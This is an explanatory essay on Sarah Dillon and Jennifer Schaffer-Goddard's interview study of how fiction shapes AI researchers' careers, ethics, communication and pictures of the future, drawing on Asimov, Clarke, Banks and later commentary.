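# What AI researchers read: Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's study of fiction in AI research

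## What did the study ask, and how was it done?

For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty artificial intelligence (AI) researchers in the United Kingdom to find out whether and how the literature they read for pleasure affects their work. Literature here means novels, stories, plays and other imaginative writing. Much of what the interviewees brought up was science fiction (SF), fiction built on imagined science, technology or future societies, and some also talked about film and television. The study appeared in the journal *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*, online in 2022 and in a numbered issue in 2023.

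People have remarked for decades on the tie between AI and SF. In a 2017 book, the computer scientist Hector Levesque even defined AI as the attempt to make computers act like the ones in films. Willard McCarty, who edits the journal that published the study, quoted that definition in *AI & SF?* (2022) and suspected that Levesque meant it. McCarty was asking colleagues for thorough work on the subject at the time, and he passed on Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's complaint that there had been plenty of remarks but very few empirical studies. He also called their question "biographical", which is fair because they asked about the reading lives of particular people and left aside the larger puzzle of why AI as a field always seems to be about the future.

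Dillon had described the same gap in *On the influence of literature on science*, a short essay from 2018. Scholars of literature and science have long held that influence runs in both directions. Aldous Huxley thought this was obvious in 1963, and in 1978 the scholar G. S. Rousseau saw no reason to doubt that each side affects the other about equally. But Rousseau also noticed that scholars had examined only the influence of science on literature in any detail. One likely reason is that a critic can look for Darwin's influence in a Victorian novel by reading it, whereas somebody has to ask scientists which novels they were reading when they wrote a paper, because they don't usually cite them.

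### Why the authors looked beyond direct influence

People who argue that fiction shapes science tend to cite cases of direct influence, in which an idea in a story leads people to build a real technology. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022), a summary of the study for a London School of Economics blog, discusses two proposed examples. Both involve the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, and neither shows a story leading directly to a real technology.

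The novelist Arthur C. Clarke often gets the credit for inventing the communications satellite, which he proposed in a letter to the editor rather than in a novel. In *Peacetime Uses for V2*, Clarke (1945) wrote to the magazine *Wireless World* about what the German V2 rocket might be good for after the war. Most of the letter is about research. Rockets could carry instruments into the ionosphere, the layers of the upper atmosphere that radio engineers had until then studied only from the ground. A rocket travelling at 8 kilometres per second parallel to the Earth's surface would keep circling it as an "artificial satellite". At the end of the letter, Clarke added a possibility for "perhaps half a century ahead". A satellite at the right distance would orbit the Earth every 24 hours and so stay above the same spot, and three of them, 120 degrees apart, could relay television and microwave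 signals to the whole planet.

Clarke was then a young officer in the Royal Air Force. A longer article on the idea followed in the same magazine that October. According to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications*, Clarke then forgot about the February letter until engineers at the Sri Lankan broadcasting corporation brought it up in 1968. By then the first commercial satellite of the kind had been in orbit for three years. Clarke did not discover the orbit itself, which History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts Communication by Geosynchronous Satellites* traces to a book on space travel that Herman Potočnik published in Berlin in 1929.

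The public came to see Clarke as the satellite's inventor, an easy mistake given the fame of his novels and the decades he spent promoting satellites after the letter. *The Godfather of Satellites* (Skogerboe, 2020), a master's thesis on his public advocacy, follows that campaign, which included appearances before the US Congress and the United Nations and more than twenty pieces for *Playboy*.

The other case more plausibly started in fiction. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, worked on the space elevator, a structure for lifting cargo into orbit without rockets, which Dillon traces to one of Clarke's works of fiction. In Web of Stories' *My real life designs for Arthur C Clarke's space elevator*, an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky remembered spending about six months on it with scientists at Livermore, the American weapons and research laboratory. The basic design was a pulley with a belt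 of carbon fibre, or something equally strong, running from the ground to a point higher than a geostationary satellite and back down. It might have lifted cargo into space for a few dollars a pound, but a single meteorite could have destroyed it in minutes. Minsky therefore worked out a version made of many separate devices, each hooked to the next by a flexible cable, which in principle could survive an accident. Nobody built either version. The second would have had thousands of tons of equipment rushing up and down, and Minsky came to think the risks were probably too high for anyone ever to try it.

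No technology came of this, so it fails as an example of direct influence. Yet Minsky, a leading scientist, spent half a year on an idea that Clarke had popularised. In *Why I decided to work on the space elevator*, Minsky (2011) said he wanted to make science fiction "more real" and space travel cheap. A historian who counted only finished inventions would leave out those six months, though they are surely evidence of some kind of influence.

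Dillon concluded that direct influence is very rare, and that many of the famous cases are apocryphal or at least less clear-cut than they look. The study therefore asked a wider question. Even if stories seldom supply blueprints, they may affect which problems a researcher finds interesting or why that person entered the field, and a search for direct influence alone would miss these effects.

### The project behind the study

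The study is part of the AI Narratives Project, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge set up with the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. "AI narratives" are the stories, fictional and nonfictional, that people tell about intelligent machines. Dillon, a literary scholar in Cambridge's Faculty of English, joined the project as one of its leaders. The University of Cambridge's *Dr Sarah Dillon to join Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* gave her term as 2017 to 2020. Schaffer-Goddard had written a master's dissertation in the same faculty in 2016 on Alan Turing's imitation game, the test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation.

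Between May 2017 and May 2018, the project held four workshops for more than 150 people, including AI scientists, historians, journalists and civil servants. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the Royal Society's November 2018 write-up, is mostly about the public. Its contributors worried that familiar stories of humanoid robots, utopias and catastrophes had become far removed from the actual science, and that this could distort public debate, regulation and funding. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard instead asked how stories affect the scientists. Both spoke at the third workshop, in July 2017, which dealt partly with how narratives shape the technology's development. The 2018 write-up listed their paper as forthcoming in 2019, but it was published about three years later than planned.

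### The interviews

The interviews took place in 2017 and 2018, according to Ghazu, who restates the study's method in *Artificial intelligence and the literary imagination*, an essay mainly about self-driving cars in a novel by John Marrs. This fits the Royal Society write-up, which refers to qualitative findings on researchers and SF from the July 2017 workshop, so at least some of the interviews had probably happened by then. All of them took place well before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

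Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard sent an interview request to the mailing list of the Leverhulme Centre. They then picked twenty people, aiming for a balance of women and men and a wide range of career stages. The final group had ten women and ten men, from early-career postdoctoral researchers to experienced professors. Some worked in universities, and Ghazu mentions both the public and the private sector. The interviewees came from various countries, but all were living in the UK at the time and had lived and worked abroad. Each signed a consent form.

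The study included equal numbers of men and women, although men are a large majority in AI research. This was a sensible choice for a study this size, because twenty researchers chosen at random could easily have included only three or four women. Recruiting through the mailing list is harder to defend, because people who sign up for news from a centre on the future of intelligence may already like thinking about imagined futures.

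The interviewees had a wide range of specialisms. Ghazu's list includes several kinds of robotics, among them swarms (many simple robots acting together) and machines modelled on living things. Other interviewees worked on computational linguistics, network technology, or affective computing, the branch of the field that deals with human emotion. Many worked on machine learning, in which programs improve by finding patterns in data. Some of them did mathematical work on Bayesian methods, which handle uncertainty by revising probabilities as data come in, and others applied machine learning to healthcare. The list also includes AI safety, diagrammatic reasoning, and image and signal processing. There is little reason to expect one kind of book to matter equally to all these researchers, since far more novels are about robots than about Bayesian quadrature, a technique for estimating integrals.

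The interviewers asked what the researchers liked to read, going back to their early years. They also asked what effect, if any, the researchers believed this reading had had on their careers, ways of thinking or practice as scientists. One limit of this method is that it collects the researchers' own views of what influenced them.

In a long interview, a researcher can bring up a detective story that a survey of science fiction would have left out, and explain how it relates to their work. A questionnaire would have reached more people for the same effort, but its answer options have to be written in advance, and in 2017 nobody had a tested list of the ways a novel might matter to an AI researcher.

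### From answers to categories

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard used these conversations to identify six areas in which literature plays a role: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and the modelling of sociotechnical futures (possible futures described by both their technology and the society that uses it). They offer the six as the start of a taxonomy that other scholars can correct.

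The scheme of six areas seems to have taken some time to settle. In 2018, the Royal Society write-up called for a large survey of SF's influence on AI researchers, and named career choice, research direction, community formation, science communication, and "social and ethical thinking". These roughly match five of the six areas. The modelling of futures was not listed separately. Perhaps it was included in "social" thinking at that point, and the authors separated it later.

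They also counted mentions of literary works. A chart in Dillon's summary shows how many times each work came up and how many interviewees mentioned it. Both figures are useful with only twenty interviewees, because a high total can mean that many people mentioned a book or that one enthusiast mentioned it repeatedly.

The twenty interviews were spread thinly over six areas, and several of Dillon's examples come from one researcher each. This helps to explain the article's unusual form, which combines the interviews in every category with a synthesis of existing evidence, such as a television documentary in which scientists and technologists talk about how they came to their careers, or earlier findings on virtual reality researchers and cyberpunk, the SF of hackers and computer networks. *What AI researchers read* gives two reasons for this approach, which are to pull together the scattered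 research in a fairly new area and to let readers see the new findings in context. A lone remark about a novel carries more weight beside similar remarks from other people. The drawback is that only the interviews come from the balanced group of ten women and ten men, while the older testimony is whatever earlier writers and film-makers happened to record.

The authors call the study a pilot, meaning a small first study that finds categories and questions for larger studies to test. A pilot can reveal a form of influence that nobody had thought to look for, but it cannot measure how common that influence is among AI researchers. Dillon wrote in 2022 that the taxonomy still needed testing with quantitative methods as well as interviews, across different media, groups of people and sciences.

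Since this study of twenty readers, Dillon has turned to what Alan Turing read. Her University of Cambridge staff profile, *Prof. Sarah Dillon*, lists a book in preparation on his literary influences and a chapter called "What Turing Read", due in 2027.

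## What roles does fiction play in AI researchers' careers and daily work?

*What AI researchers read* sorts the interviewees' answers into six roles that literature can play in the field:

- Research focus: a story helps along a project that has already begun, or opens a new line of work.
- Career choice: a story draws somebody into the field.
- Community formation: researchers share a stock of stories, which helps them feel like a group and explain ideas to one another and to students.
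- Science communication: researchers use famous stories, or argue with them, when they explain their work to the public.
- Ethical thinking: a story gives researchers a way into moral questions about their work.
- Modelling of sociotechnical futures: a story works out in detail what a society with some new technology might be like.

The same writer can fill more than one role on this list. Isaac Asimov's robot stories helped bring one interviewee into robotics, and a communal area at a research centre is named after him. The roles describe what readers do with a story, so they don't work as categories of books.

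### Research focus

One interviewee, who worked on network technology, remembered how William Gibson's *Neuromancer* affected his team when the novel came out in 1984. Its hero is a hacker who connects his brain to "cyberspace", where the world's data appear as a glowing landscape. Dillon reports that the book made the team think about a cooler interface but did not give them their research ideas. This modest claim is easy to believe, because a novelist can describe what a network might look like to its user without knowing how to send data through one.

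Dillon also cites wider evidence that cyberpunk affected what virtual reality researchers chose to work on. The main example is *True Names* (1981), a novella by Vernor Vinge that slightly predates cyberpunk proper. Vinge's hackers meet in a shared virtual world and hide their real names, because anyone who learns a hacker's name can threaten that person in ordinary life. A shared virtual world is much more central to virtual reality research than a cooler interface was to a networking team's work. But Vinge also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, so *True Names* may partly be a case of one computer scientist's ideas reaching others through a story.

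The third example involves no imagined technology. A researcher in affective computing said that Agatha Christie's books had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Christie's detectives use small signs to work out what suspects feel and what they are hiding, and affective computing researchers try to get programs to do something similar with faces and voices. Still, "research focus" is an awkward label for this influence. *Neuromancer* affected what a team wanted to build, whereas Christie seems to have taught a researcher something about people that she could use in any project. A larger study might need to separate these two kinds of influence.

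*Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) analyses 121 mentions of fictional robots in computing papers. Philosophical papers mentioned them more often than technical or theoretical ones. That fits the networking researcher's account that the novel affected the team's idea of a good interface but not the underlying research. However, counting mentions would miss this kind of influence, since a team whose interface was influenced by *Neuromancer* would have no need to cite it in a paper about the network.

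### Career choice

Asimov's robot stories were an important reason one interviewee went into cognitive robotics, the branch of robotics concerned with machines that perceive, reason and learn. The interviewee wanted to be, in Dillon's phrase, "the real Susan Calvin". Calvin, a "robopsychologist" in many of the stories, works for a robot manufacturer and figures out what has gone wrong in a robot's reasoning when it behaves strangely. Her job closely matches the interviewee's later field, whereas a child who simply liked robots could have gone into motors or factory automation.

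Marvin Minsky, who spent six months on the space elevator, gave a similar account of how he began. Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Minsky on Asimov's "Runaround", which *Astounding* published in March 1942, when Minsky was fourteen. After it appeared, Minsky said, "I never stopped thinking about how minds might work." The story also introduced Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority.

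The outside evidence Dillon mentions here is *How William Shatner Changed the World*, a television documentary about the careers of scientists and technologists. Shatner played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*. The makers of a programme with that title had little reason to interview engineers who never liked the series, so it can show that *Star Trek* influenced some careers but is very weak evidence of how common this is.

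Much of the testimony in this area also comes from people who are not neutral. Musa Giuliano, for example, repeats Ben Bova's 1974 claim that most of the men who had walked on the Moon traced their careers to early reading of SF. Bova may have been right, but at the time he edited the SF magazine that succeeded *Astounding*.

Dillon thinks more research on early reading could help people who run schemes to attract students into science and engineering. For that purpose, it would be important to know whether Asimov gave the interviewee a new ambition or a name for an existing one. If stories mostly give names to existing ambitions, handing out copies of *I, Robot* in schools will recruit few children who don't already like robots.

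### Community formation

At one of the major AI research centres in the UK, two communal areas are named after the SF writers Isaac Asimov and Iain M. Banks. Banks was a Scottish novelist whose Culture books describe a rich interstellar society run largely by artificial minds. One researcher told the interviewers that she took the names as a sign that reading these authors was important.

This story is some of the best evidence in the study, because part of it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how a book affected them. Any visitor can see the room names, and somebody at the centre chose them. The researcher's reaction also shows how leisure reading can turn into something closer to a professional expectation. She worked out from the name of a room that she should read Banks, without anyone telling her to.

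Dillon also reports that SF helps researchers explain ideas to colleagues and students. Musa Giuliano suggests how this might work, drawing on what the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander wrote about fables. People who have absorbed a fable remember its basic plot, and its title comes to mind when a real situation has a similar plot. The phrase "sour grapes" can then replace a long explanation. HAL, from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is similarly vivid shorthand for a machine that turns on its crew to carry out its mission. Such shorthand works only for listeners who know the story.

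There is evidence of this shared culture outside the UK too. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to find out what had led the roboticist Hans Moravec to write popular books about the future of machines. In the passage that Musa Giuliano quotes, Geraci recalled that SF came up in nearly every conversation, and that the other person raised it far more often than Geraci did. Students and staff mentioned Asimov, Philip K. Dick and Neal Stephenson, along with several films and television series. Few of them thought that robotics arose directly from SF. The UK interviewees held a similar view, and Geraci found it without recruiting through a mailing list about the future of intelligence.

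Some teachers have deliberately used this connection, and Musa Giuliano cites several proposals for university courses that introduce AI and computer science through science fiction. These courses would teach the shorthand to students who don't already know it, which might matter a good deal if knowing the stories is part of belonging to the field.

### Science communication

Researchers also have to deal with stories they did not choose. Many of the interviewees talked about *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator*, *Star Wars* and *Robot and Frank*, a gentler film about an ageing burglar and his robot carer. According to Dillon, these stories sometimes influence the researchers, but more often researchers need to know them because the public does. An interviewee might use a film as an example of what a robot could do, or start with it and then explain why it is nothing like the science.

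So a researcher can think *The Terminator* is silly and still have to know it well. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies, describes this difficulty in Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*. When the institute began talking about AI's risks, every article about its work featured a Terminator. Javorsky objected that this leads people to imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real AI systems have no malice.

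Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, has had the same experience and sounds more irritated by it. In remarks that Musa Giuliano quotes, Bostrom called it "bizarre" that so many people want to discuss the plots of novels and films as soon as the future of machine intelligence comes up. Musa Giuliano adds that images that look good on screen, such as a metal skeleton with a machine gun, may lead audiences to overlook dangers that are more likely or more serious but less suited to film.

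Researchers seem to write about fictional robots differently from journalists. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* found that most mentions of these robots were neutral or utopian, and argued that researchers make too little use of the dystopian side of SF. The interviewees' need to correct ideas from *The Terminator* may therefore come largely from what other people watch.

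Correcting a story takes some skill as a reader. Asimov's laws are the standard case, because people often cite them as if they were a serious proposal for keeping robots safe. The researcher Kanta Dihal found them in a 100-page US Navy report, and called this "slightly terrifying". In *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge article about the AI Narratives Project, Dihal points out that Asimov needed the laws to fail: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury goes round in circles because the order it has to obey and the danger it has to avoid exactly balance. A researcher who knows the stories can use them to explain to an audience why the laws would not work.

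More interviewees raised this role than most of the others. Their accounts of it also depend less on self-knowledge, because people can be fairly sure that someone asked about killer robots at last month's public lecture, while they may be wrong about why they became roboticists. However, the effect is mainly on how researchers talk about their work. A scientist could explain at every public event that *The Terminator* is wrong without changing their research.

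### Ethical thinking

Both of Dillon's main examples of ethical thinking differ from the usual robot stories. One researcher named the Russian film-maker Andrei Tarkovsky, whose work offered a way to think about minds that went beyond the philosophical literature. The obvious film to connect with this is *Solaris* (1972), in which a planet sends the crew of a space station living copies of people they remember. A psychologist has to decide how to treat a copy of his dead wife, and the copy gradually learns what she is. A philosopher can set out the same problem in a paragraph, but the film gives viewers two and a half hours with her, which makes it harder to treat the question of whether she has a mind as only a puzzle.

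Another interviewee said that Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* had helped to cultivate an "ethical self-consciousness". The novel is about a doctor's wife in provincial France whose expectations of love and luxury, drawn partly from romantic novels, lead her into affairs, debt and suicide. It doesn't deal with technology, so if it helps a scientist, it does so by making them more alert to their own motives and self-deceptions. It may also be useful to people who came to their career through exciting stories, because its heroine is misled by the stories she reads.

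Musa Giuliano quotes the psychologist Keith Oatley and colleagues, who compare fiction to a flight simulator. Readers can practise being among other people in unfamiliar situations, much as a trainee pilot can safely practise a bad landing. The comparison suits *Solaris* quite well, but nobody checks a novel against real life the way engineers check a flight simulator against real aircraft. A reader may therefore practise dealing with characters who behave unlike any real person.

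Dillon makes the fairly strong claim that such stories encourage researchers to reflect on their work, which direction to take it, and its wider consequences. The two examples support the part about reflection, but neither includes a decision, such as dropping or redesigning a project after seeing a Tarkovsky film. She also recommends using literature to teach science students to consider the ethics of their research. A novel can start a good seminar discussion even if it never changes an experiment, so this recommendation doesn't need such a strong claim.

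### A shared canon as gateway and gatekeeper

If researchers recognise one another partly by the stories they know, people who don't know those stories may find it harder to join in. Dillon worries that shared knowledge of SF may help some people enter AI but keep others out, especially if white British and American men wrote most of the dominant stories. She says the interviews suggest this might be so, and refers readers to her chart of the works the interviewees mentioned.

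The works she discusses by name mostly fit the pattern. The SF novelists among the interviewees' choices include Gibson, Asimov, Banks and Kim Stanley Robinson, all white men who wrote in English. Mary Shelley is the exception, if *Frankenstein* counts as SF. The choices outside SF are more varied and include Christie, Flaubert and Tarkovsky. Researchers' private reading therefore seems wider than the books they can expect colleagues to know, though even the wider list is entirely European and North American.

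Lists of favourite novels from the technology industry look much the same. According to the magazine Nautilus, Bill Gates named Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin named Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon named Banks's Culture series. Two of these three writers also came up in the UK interviews or in Geraci's conversations in Pittsburgh. This makes a shared canon more plausible, although magazines choose which billionaires to ask, so these three may not be typical.

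But the identities of the canon's authors are not enough to show exclusion, because the canon must also put somebody off. The closest evidence in the interviews comes from the researcher who felt that she should read Asimov and Banks, and her case could support either side. She noticed an expectation that nobody had explained to her, which is how an informal barrier would feel to a newcomer. Yet she also learned from the names what to read, so they may have worked as an invitation. She was already a researcher when interviewed, as were all twenty interviewees. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard were looking for practising AI researchers, so anyone the canon had shut out of AI would not have been interviewed.

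Research on film shows more clearly how exclusion might happen. In *Who makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues examined 142 influential films about AI from 1920 to 2020 and found 116 AI scientists, engineers and companies that build AI. Only nine of these (8%) were female, including an alien and an emoji, whereas women are 22% of real AI professionals. Of the 38 characters presented as geniuses, 37 are male. This may matter because, as Cave and colleagues point out, earlier research has found that women lose interest in fields that prize brilliance above other qualities.

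One of the nine is Susan Calvin in the 2004 film *I, Robot*, where she is a man's subordinate employee. A girl who knew Calvin only from the film would have found a less inspiring model than Asimov's readers did, though Asimov was one of the white men in the canon. An author's sex is at best a rough guide to which readers will feel welcome in a book. Cave and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of women working in science and technology called Dana Scully a role model. Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, was also created by a man. The figure deserves some caution because one of the survey's publishers was 21st Century Fox, the company behind the series.

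Science Focus' *Racial inequality exacerbated by 'white AI'* summarises a related argument about race. Cambridge researchers argue that stories and images usually make AI itself look white, and that this could help to produce a racially uniform workforce. Beth Singler, another member of the AI Narratives team, goes further in the University of Cambridge article, saying that young white men write most AI narratives for people like themselves and that this "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". All three arguments come from the Leverhulme Centre, which also ran the project behind the interviews, so they don't come from independent groups. They also concern different things: the characters on screen, the appearance of the machines, and the people who write the stories.

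The interviews reasonably support the idea that AI researchers have some SF in common and that its authors are a narrow group, but they provide almost no evidence that this keeps people out of the field. Dillon leaves the gatekeeping role for others to investigate. They would need to talk to people who left AI or decided against it. They could also ask new lab members which references they didn't understand in their first few months, and whether that mattered to them.

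## Which stories inform researchers' pictures of the future, and how?

The last of the six roles concerns the societies that AI research might help to produce. Dillon reports that SF dominated this part of the interviews, and she names Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Her third example, from outside SF, is the Bloomsbury group, a circle of early twentieth-century English writers, artists and thinkers whose lives and books came up as a model for a future without work. She doesn't explain how the two SF series were useful, so the novels themselves are the best guide to what a researcher could have found in them.

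### Mars, the Culture and Bloomsbury

Robinson published *Red Mars*, *Green Mars* and *Blue Mars* between 1992 and 1996. They follow the settlement of Mars over about two centuries, beginning with a hundred colonists, most of them scientists and engineers. The colonists soon disagree about whether to give the planet breathable air and open water or leave it as they found it. Later they fight the corporations that want to control Mars, lose one revolution, win another and write a constitution. Intelligent machines matter little to the plot, so an AI researcher who reads the trilogy for a picture of the future is probably getting a long, detailed account of technical people whose project becomes political. In Nature's *Sci-fi icon Kim Stanley Robinson* (2024), Robinson complained of "so much bad fiction about anthropomorphizing AI".

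In Banks's Culture novels, people live for centuries and do more or less as they like, while machine Minds run their ships and artificial worlds. Only a minority of his readers read these books. In *Iain M Banks’ Universe*, Spufford (2013) reports Banks saying that his realistic novels sold four or five times as well as his SF.

Bloomsbury makes some sense as a choice because one of its members was the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote about jobs lost to machines, or "technological unemployment". *Work in the Future* (2026) explains that his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" treated this as a temporary step towards a better standard of living with less work. Keynes expected that people would then find it hard to use their free time well. His friends offer one answer, since they painted, wrote, argued and had complicated love affairs.

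An obvious gap in the model is that much of this freedom depended on inherited money and live-in servants. Virginia Woolf, another member, said in *A Room of One's Own* that a woman who wanted to write needed £500 a year and a room with a lock on the door. Machines might one day do the servants' work, but somebody would still have to provide the income. Most of the group also worked hard, so they are better evidence of what people do when they can choose their work than of how people live without work.

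### How a story can serve as a model

Dillon says that literature offers "anticipatory narrative models" of possible futures. A narrative model is a story used as a simplified world for thinking through how a real situation might work. The writer sets some conditions, such as a machine that can do any job, and works out how people live under them. The reader then compares those conditions with the real ones and asks how much of the outcome would still hold given the differences.

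Scholars of SF call the invented condition the "novum". *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a paper hostile to most speculation about AI, quotes the researcher Isabella Hermann, who explains that a novum has to be imaginable within the story but needn't be possible in reality. A story can therefore be a poor prediction and still a useful model. The linguist Emily Bender makes the same distinction in *Building Worlds Through Better Reading (with Reo Eveleth)* (2025), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast she co-hosts. She says SF is about "what would happen, if" rather than what will happen.

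SF about AI has a mixed record as prediction. Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, scored well-known stories against the way AI actually developed. None from before 2017 clearly described the core mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), about people who raise digital creatures that a company sells as companions, ranked first. It scored 8.5 out of 10 on how AI would reach its users and affect society, but only 4.7 on what AI would be able to do. In the story, the company fails, its virtual world becomes obsolete, and the people who love the creatures struggle to pay to move them to a new one.

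These are one person's scores, but they show the pattern one would hope for if stories are mainly useful for social consequences. N. K. Jemisin, one of six SF writers whom Nautilus interviewed, remembers the opposite pattern in older SF, which she thinks often got a technology right but missed how people would use it and break it. Chiang may be an exception, and SF novels aren't necessarily more reliable about society than about technology.

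Dillon worked on narrative models with Claire Craig, a former director of the UK Government Office for Science. Their book *Storylistening* (2021) argues that people who make high-level public decisions should pay attention to stories and understand their effects. Dillon's University of Cambridge profile lists four functions of stories that matter for this purpose:

- Stories offer alternative points of view.
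- They create collective identities and hold them together.
- They work as narrative models.
- They help people anticipate what may come.

The Culture novels can serve all of these functions. Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) notes that *Consider Phlebas* and *Matter* show the Culture from the viewpoint of somebody raised outside it. Naming a room at a research centre after Banks makes the books part of a group's identity. The other two functions, modelling and anticipation, are easy to confuse. A novel about a Victorian bank failure could model how panics spread today without anticipating anything. The sixth role combines the two, because the researchers use a story as a model to help them anticipate the future.

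The word "listening" matters too, because Dillon and Craig want decision-makers to learn from stories. By contrast, Reo Eveleth, the journalist who was the guest on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, knows many SF writers who earn most of their money telling stories about the future for governments and technology companies, often to change how the public feels about a technology. Dillon and Craig made the case for SF in particular in Vector's *Futures* (2023), an issue of the British Science Fiction Association's journal that also had a piece on SF and the UK's defence research laboratory.

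### Working through the Culture

Banks builds the Culture on two large assumptions: energy and materials are so plentiful that nobody needs money or a job, and the Minds, which are vastly more intelligent than any human, are fond of people and mostly treat them well. The Culture is already thousands of years old when the novels take place, so Banks doesn't have to show how anyone built the first Mind and ensured its goodwill.

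This is a serious omission for an AI researcher, because ensuring that a very capable machine has good aims is a central problem of AI safety. A reader who concludes from the novels that superintelligent machines will probably be kind has mistaken one of Banks's assumptions for a result.

Banks explores how people live once both assumptions hold. Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), is one of the Culture's best players of board games, and he is bored. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks a Mind whether it could write music like his, and what the point of composing would be if it could. The Mind can, and it replies that people still climb mountains although an aircraft could drop them at the top. The composer's question is close to the one Keynes raised about free time, with the added difficulty that machines are also better than people at their hobbies.

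Banks also often writes about power. Gurgeh travels to a cruel empire to compete in the game that decides who rules it, and learns afterwards that the Culture's machines manoeuvred him into going because they wanted the empire to fall. Before *Look to Windward* begins, the Culture's meddling in another society has set off a civil war that killed billions. The Culture meant well both times. So even if engineers could guarantee a machine's goodwill, it would still be unclear how much people really decide when the machines can always out-think them. Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), distrusts the machines so much that he fights for the Culture's enemies.

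The biggest difference between the Culture and the real world is probably ownership. Nobody owns a Mind, and as Nautilus points out, the Culture has no place for billionaires and their influence. Today's most capable AI systems belong to companies. In August 2026 Kane interviewed the historian Jill Lepore in *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*. Lepore thinks a few corporations are already building a state in which their machines govern people without consent. Even if she is wrong, clever machines alone don't guarantee the equality Banks describes. It also depends on who owns them, a question the novels largely remove.

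In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), Lepore's favourite among the early works, a machine provides everything, much as machines do in Banks's Culture. But Forster's characters each live alone in a cell-like room, and people die when the Machine breaks down. Forster and Banks reach opposite outcomes from machine-made plenty because novelists choose their endings. A novel can therefore show only that an outcome is coherent, unlike a computer simulation, whose rules produce the result. The comparison is still useful because it highlights differences between the two worlds. The Culture's machines can think and repair themselves, and its people travel and meet, whereas Forster's characters hardly ever leave their rooms and no longer understand the Machine they depend on.

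### Drama and prudence

The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that science fiction is "cultural brainstorming" but that fiction "rewards maximizing drama, not sensible, prudent problem solving". She thinks developing a real product also takes lawyers, researchers, shareholders and the public, who will bear the consequences of any mistakes.

The Culture novels have this bias. Contented people make poor plots, so Banks sets much of the action at the society's edges, among spies, mercenaries and wars. The citizens living pleasantly at home would be the best guide to life after work, but they are mostly in the background. Readers who know this can partly correct for it by giving less weight to the fighting and more to the incidental details. Some authors need less correction. Eveleth finds that Robinson sometimes explores practical questions so thoroughly that he delays the plot.

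*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) describes a more ambitious view of SF as fairly common among scholars, though the paper largely departs from it. On this view, stories let the public test scenarios, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and take seriously some that sounded far-fetched. That is a lot to expect of fiction, since a good novelist can make almost anything seem plausible. Grba makes a more modest claim, that SF about AI may supply metaphors for thought experiments but can't supply valid forecasts or assessments of technology, because writers tailor it for popular consumption. That seems right, and it is compatible with the sixth role, since nothing Dillon reports suggests that anyone used Banks to estimate a date or a probability.

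### Warnings read as blueprints

In a 2023 essay that the hosts of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 read out, the British SF writer Charles Stross blamed the present state of technology on "dystopian novels mistaken for instruction manuals". One of his examples is Mark Zuckerberg spending $10 billion trying to build the Metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's dystopian *Snow Crash*. Cory Doctorow told Nautilus that his first novel is about how horrific an economy based on reputation would be, but that many readers wrote to him excitedly to say they were going to build the technology in it.

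In the most famous case, Elon Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" in June 2018. Literary Hub doubts that Musk has taken the right lessons from Banks's novels, if he has read them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, drew on Banks's Culture novels in more detail in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He retold *The Player of Games* as a story in which the Culture's values win even at a game designed by a ruthless society. That is a fair account of the game, but it leaves out how the machines got Gurgeh, the protagonist, to play.

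Leaders can also use a story as the source of a question rather than as a blueprint. On a World Economic Forum podcast, an interviewer asked Amodei whether people would get through AI's "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. The phrase comes from *Contact*, the 1997 film of Carl Sagan's novel, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their own. Amodei answered that the risk is real but that people can deal with it if they work together.

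By 2026 it was common to accuse technology leaders of misreading their favourite books. Lepore says in a new book that they read a lot of SF and read it badly. Díez (2026), in *La ciencia ficción que leyeron (y malinterpretaron) los tecnoligarcas*, told Spanish readers that these magnates admit that SF strongly influences their visions of the future, and that their interpretations of it now affect everybody's lives. Ferguson (2026), in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, warned against expecting a "utopia of effortless abundance" from AI, but also looked to SF for guidance, choosing a more realistic writer.

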